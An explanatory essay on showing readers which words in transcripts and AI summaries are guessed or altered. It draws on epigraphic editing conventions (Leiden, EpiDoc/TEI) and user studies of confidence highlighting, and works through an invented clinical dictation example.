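Editors of ancient texts faced this problem long before computers. An inscription may have a hole in the middle of a name, and an editor who prints the full name has to show readers which letters are on the stone and which are a guess. In 1931, classical scholars meeting in Leiden agreed on a set of brackets and dots for this purpose. Editors of inscriptions and papyri still use these signs, known as the Leiden conventions.

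The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) maintains a standard for digital editions that uses tags around the text to make similar distinctions. EpiDoc (2026), a group that adapts the standard to ancient documents, bases its guidelines on the Leiden distinctions.

Scribes also made silent repairs. TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* gives two examples from a medieval Latin manuscript in which the copyist replaced a word with a more familiar one that looked similar, such as "mens" for "iners". The new words made no sense in context, so an editor has a chance to notice them. A language model's replacements usually make sense, so its readers depend more on marks that show which words were guessed.

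### One damaged sentence

Suppose a line in an old hospital record begins "Gave Mrs Har", followed by a hole about three letters wide. Next comes "fifteen", with its last four letters smudged, then "grians of quin" and a torn edge. An editor could print:

Gave Mrs Har[...] fifṭẹẹṇ gr⸢ai⸣ns of quin[ine]

| Printed | TEI tags | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Har[...] | `Har<gap reason="lost" quantity="3" unit="char"/>` | Three letters are missing, and the editor offers no reading |
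| fifṭẹẹṇ | `fif<unclear reason="damage">teen</unclear>` | The letters are partly visible but uncertain |
| gr⸢ai⸣ns | `<choice><sic>grians</sic><corr>grains</corr></choice>` | The page is clear, and the editor corrected it |
| quin[ine] | `quin<supplied reason="lost">ine</supplied>` | The letters are missing, and the editor supplied them |

The half brackets come from a 1980 revision of the signs. *Aligning EpiDoc with Krummrey-Panciera 1980* (Bodard, 2025) matches that revision to EpiDoc's guidance. An editor less sure of "quinine" could print quin[ine(?)], following an example of a doubtful restoration in *Editorial restoration* (Tupman and Bodard, 2026).

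The tags can also record who proposed a reading, how sure that person was and which other source it came from. TEI records confidence in a reading separately from the amount of damage, because an editor can sometimes read badly damaged text with certainty.

A single "low confidence" label would lose most of this information. The editor is almost certain of "grains" and "quinine", so neither word would get the label, even though the page has neither in full. The hole has no word to label. Only "fifteen" might get one, and the label wouldn't show whether the letters were smudged or absent. The reader needs to know which, because a better photograph may make the smudged number legible, but finding the missing name requires another document, such as an admissions register.

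The same four cases can occur in a pipeline: a recogniser has low confidence in a word, a cough hides a word, a model fills the gap, or a model changes a word that was clear. Code should assign the marks based on each span's record, because models often fail to follow an instruction to mark unreadable text.

### Highlighting doubtful words in transcripts

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested whether underlining words with low confidence scores helps people correct transcripts. Thirty-six native German speakers each corrected three Whisper transcripts while the recording played, and they could not replay it. One version of the editor underlined nothing, another underlined the roughly 4% of words with the lowest confidence scores, and a third underlined 13 to 21%.

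The participants removed 47% of the errors without highlighting, 48% with the sparse underlining and 45% with the heavy underlining. The differences were not statistically significant. Of the 16 people who left optional comments, ten described the highlighting as irritating and seven said they had started to ignore it.

The scores' inaccuracy explains much of this result. Kuhn and colleagues also ran nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings and picked the best threshold for each transcript using the correct text, which a real editor wouldn't have. Even so, the scores flagged only 36 to 64% of the wrong words, and only 41 to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. At about 50% on both measures, a transcript with 30 errors would have 30 flagged words, 15 of them correct, and someone who checked only the flagged words would miss 15 errors.

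Participants might have gained more from the marks if they could have replayed the audio, although the researchers doubt it. The older studies they cite were no more encouraging. In a 2006 study, highlighting made people's corrections to voicemail transcripts slightly more accurate but no faster. In later caption studies, deaf and hard-of-hearing people liked the idea of marks showing confidence, but some preferred captions without them after trying both.

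Marks can also be audible, for people who can't look at a screen. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) had 48 people dictate sentences, listen to a synthetic voice read the transcript back once, and judge whether it contained an error.

| Playback | Correct judgments | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
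| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow when the recogniser was unsure | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| A beep first when the recogniser was unsure | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing only the doubtful sentences was significantly better than slowing everything, but not significantly better than normal speed. The participants were also bad at locating the errors, even though they knew what they had said. They located 62% of the dropped words, 49% of the replaced words and only 2% of the added ones, so people who rely on reading back may miss text that a model invented.

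### Highlighting likely errors in model output

These weak results may be due to the marks being too inaccurate. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by including marks based on human edits. In the study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights on words where the translation model was uncertain, and the third saw them on errors predicted by a separate model trained on human judgments. The fourth saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier human editors had changed.

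None of the highlights, including those from human editors, made the translators consistently faster. Differences between individual translators mattered more. The effect also varied with the text: two thirds of the translators who had highlights were up to twice as slow with them on biomedical abstracts, while the same share were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted. With only three translators per condition in each language, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to expect that better error detection alone will save time.

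Results for medical summaries are more promising. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of flag to a language model's summary. Red flags mark summary sentences that the patient's record doesn't seem to support, and blue flags mark important sentences in the record that the summary seems to omit. GPT-5-mini scores the sentences, and a threshold determines which ones to flag.

The threshold comes from documents with known errors. For red flags, the designer chooses an acceptable risk, such as 15%, that a summary contains an unsupported sentence without a flag. With *n* test documents, the system picks the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

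(documents with a missed error + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 99 documents, up to 14 may contain a missed error, since 15/100 is exactly 0.15. The guarantee holds on average for similar documents, not for each patient. The main tests used another language model, GPT-5, to determine what counted as an error.

At this setting, the system flagged 8 to 24% of the summary sentences and caught 83 to 95% of the unsupported ones. Finding omissions took far more reading. The system flagged about two sentences in each original for short radiology reports, but 236 for long discharge records. That was about two thirds of the text, so a clinician might as well read the whole record.

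In a preliminary test, three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, carried out 75 reviews. Without flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, coverage rose to 79.0% and reviews took no longer, but the coverage figure seems to include omissions that the system displayed and the clinicians didn't identify themselves. The share they identified themselves rose only to 60.3%, which was not a significant improvement.

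Even good drafts may not save much time if a professional must check all of them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI-written drafts for 24 cases at 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant equal in quality to their own reports. They reported no significant time savings, because they were still responsible for verifying everything.

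### Marks can reduce checking

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) studied what people do after they see a mark. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from the older GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. The participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the last saw each word shaded by its probability.

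Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without any marks. The diagram didn't change agreement, but it led people to check less: they clicked links in 31.8% of cases compared with 55.7%, and searched the web in 24.7% compared with 34.2%. Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no significant differences, and the marks didn't significantly change the time people took.

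The groups differed in scoring method and display as well as in level of detail. The shading may also have measured the wrong thing, since a model can give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit. But the study shows that more detailed marks don't necessarily make people more careful.

Wording matters when a system states its uncertainty in a sentence. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A personal phrase suits a chatbot's answer better than a transcript, because it wouldn't show which word in the transcript was in doubt.

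Marks on some words can also make the rest look verified. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of a model's answer, warns that users may reasonably assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. The danger is greatest when the scores measure how consistently a model answers, because a false claim that the model repeats every time gets the lowest doubt score. The warning rests on reasoning rather than a user test, but the missed errors in Kuhn's study show why it matters.

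Contradictions can help people notice wrong answers, even though nobody designed them as warnings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contradicted themselves. If a correcting model removes a contradiction between two notes, people lose that warning. A pipeline should keep both statements and mark the conflict.

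### What to mark and how to word it

The studies suggest that marking fewer guesses works better. In Kuhn's test, participants rated heavy underlining less useful and less accurate than sparse underlining. Systems should therefore mark guesses that could change a decision, such as a model's changes to names, numbers, dates and negations. They should also mark gaps in these places, even if the model has high confidence in what belongs there. Changes to capitals and punctuation don't need marks.

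The mark should describe the problem in a few plain words, such as "not audible" or "changed from fifty". With only a score of 0.6, the reader has to work out what is wrong. Scholarly signs would be no better for a pharmacist, and even specialists need a key. In the conventions of one papyrus database, angle brackets can mean either that the editor corrected some letters (EpiDoc) or that the ancient writer left some out (Vanderbilt, Tupman and Liuzzo).

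A general notice of AI use, like the one on the Arizona police statement, can't replace these marks, but a short notice can explain what the lack of a mark means. For most pipelines, the accurate wording would be "Unmarked text has not been checked against the recording."

### When to show alternatives

EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters with Alternatives Offered* (2025) gives the example of a broken letter on an inscription that could be any of seven Greek letters. The editor listed all seven instead of choosing one. TEI uses a line of Chaucer to show how to record three readings ("wight", "wright" and "wyf") along with the manuscripts that contain each one.

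A pipeline should show alternatives when several readings are plausible and would lead to different actions. Showing "15 or 50 mg", for example, lets a pharmacist ask the doctor which dose was meant. If the recogniser's candidates are "slept well" and "slept fine", the pipeline can pick one, because the choice doesn't affect treatment.

The display should also show what supports each reading, because a reader who sees only that "fifteen" is 75% likely can't tell that the recording sounds more like "fifty".

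### Linking a claim to its source

A link to the source lets the reader check the evidence instead of trusting a score. For speech, it should play the few seconds around the doubtful word, because a word played alone is hard to understand. For a scanned page, it should open the image at the right line with the surrounding text visible. For a database result, it should show the query and the rows it returned.

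The link has to lead to the exact place in the source. Some links in Villavicencio's study were broken or irrelevant, and participants took this as a sign that the model had made a mistake. In a medical record, a wrong link could do more harm by making a reader think a claim has support. If the record lists a claim's origin as unknown, the display should show "source not found".

Links from a summary to its source can't show what the summary left out. A clinician could follow every link in a medication summary, find each statement correct and never learn that the record also mentions an allergy. To make such omissions visible, the system also has to mark the source, as the blue flags do.

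### Keeping marks through summaries and exports

Marks are easy to lose when text moves between systems. EpiDoc's guidelines keep the record of an editor's change separate from its appearance, so the same file can produce several printed styles. In an example where the writer had put "syb" for "sub", one style prints s⸢u⸣b and another prints "sub". The file still records the correction, but a reader of the plain version can't tell that one was made. Under the handbook of Menota, an archive of medieval Nordic texts, the normalised version of a text likewise keeps unclear words but drops the tags that identify them as unclear.

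A pipeline can keep its full record in a database, but the most important marks should also be in the text itself. Red underlining is lost when someone copies a sentence into a plain-text email, but a note like "15 mg [changed from fifty]" is kept. Colour also disappears on a black-and-white printout.

When the later model summarises the text, it may drop the brackets or rewrite the words inside them. If a claim in the summary depends on a marked span, code should give the summary the same mark. If the code can't trace a claim to its source, a person should check the claim before the summary goes out.

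Some export formats can't record uncertainty. A dose field that accepts only a number can't hold "15 or 50", so the system should leave it empty and ask the doctor. Before using an export, the owner can add a few test values marked as guesses and check whether the export keeps the marks.

### One clinical summary in three versions

In another invented dictation, the recogniser outputs "knee pain after a fault on sunday slept well", misses a word or two because of a cough, then outputs "allergic to aspirin toradol fifty milligrams at bedtime". It gives "fifty" a probability of 0.75 and "fifteen" 0.25. A language model changes "fault" to "fall", fills the gap left by the cough with a guess, "not", and changes "fifty" to "fifteen".

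**Unmarked**

> Knee pain after a fall on Sunday. Slept well. Not allergic to aspirin. Toradol 15 mg at bedtime.

**Marked everywhere**

> Knee pain after a fall [changed from "fault"] on Sunday [capital added, confidence 0.88]. Slept well [confidence 0.81]. Not [added, cough on recording] allergic to aspirin. Toradol [capital added] 15 mg [changed from "fifty"] at bedtime.

**Marked only where a guess could change a decision**

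> Knee pain after a fall on Sunday. Slept well. Aspirin allergy unknown because a cough covers the words before "allergic" [play 0:06]. Toradol at bedtime, dose unconfirmed (15 or 50 mg) [play 0:09]. Unmarked text has not been checked against the recording.

The unmarked version is the easiest to read but the most dangerous, because the pharmacist has no reason to question either the allergy or the dose. Toradol is in the same drug family as aspirin, so a patient allergic to aspirin may react to it.

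The second version contains all the information, but only two of its six marks matter, and those two look the same as the others. A busy reader may learn to skip all the marks. If an export removes the brackets, the text becomes identical to the unmarked version.

With the third version, the pharmacist has two questions to ask the doctor. This version also states the doubt in the sentences themselves, so readers can still see that the allergy is unknown and the dose unconfirmed if the brackets disappear. None of the user studies above tested marks chosen this way, so a hospital would need to try the design with its own staff.

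Like other marks, these can't reveal an error that the recogniser made with high confidence. Which words to mark depends on the reader. An insurer investigating the accident would care more about "fall" and "Sunday" than about the dose, so the system should let readers turn on the remaining marks.
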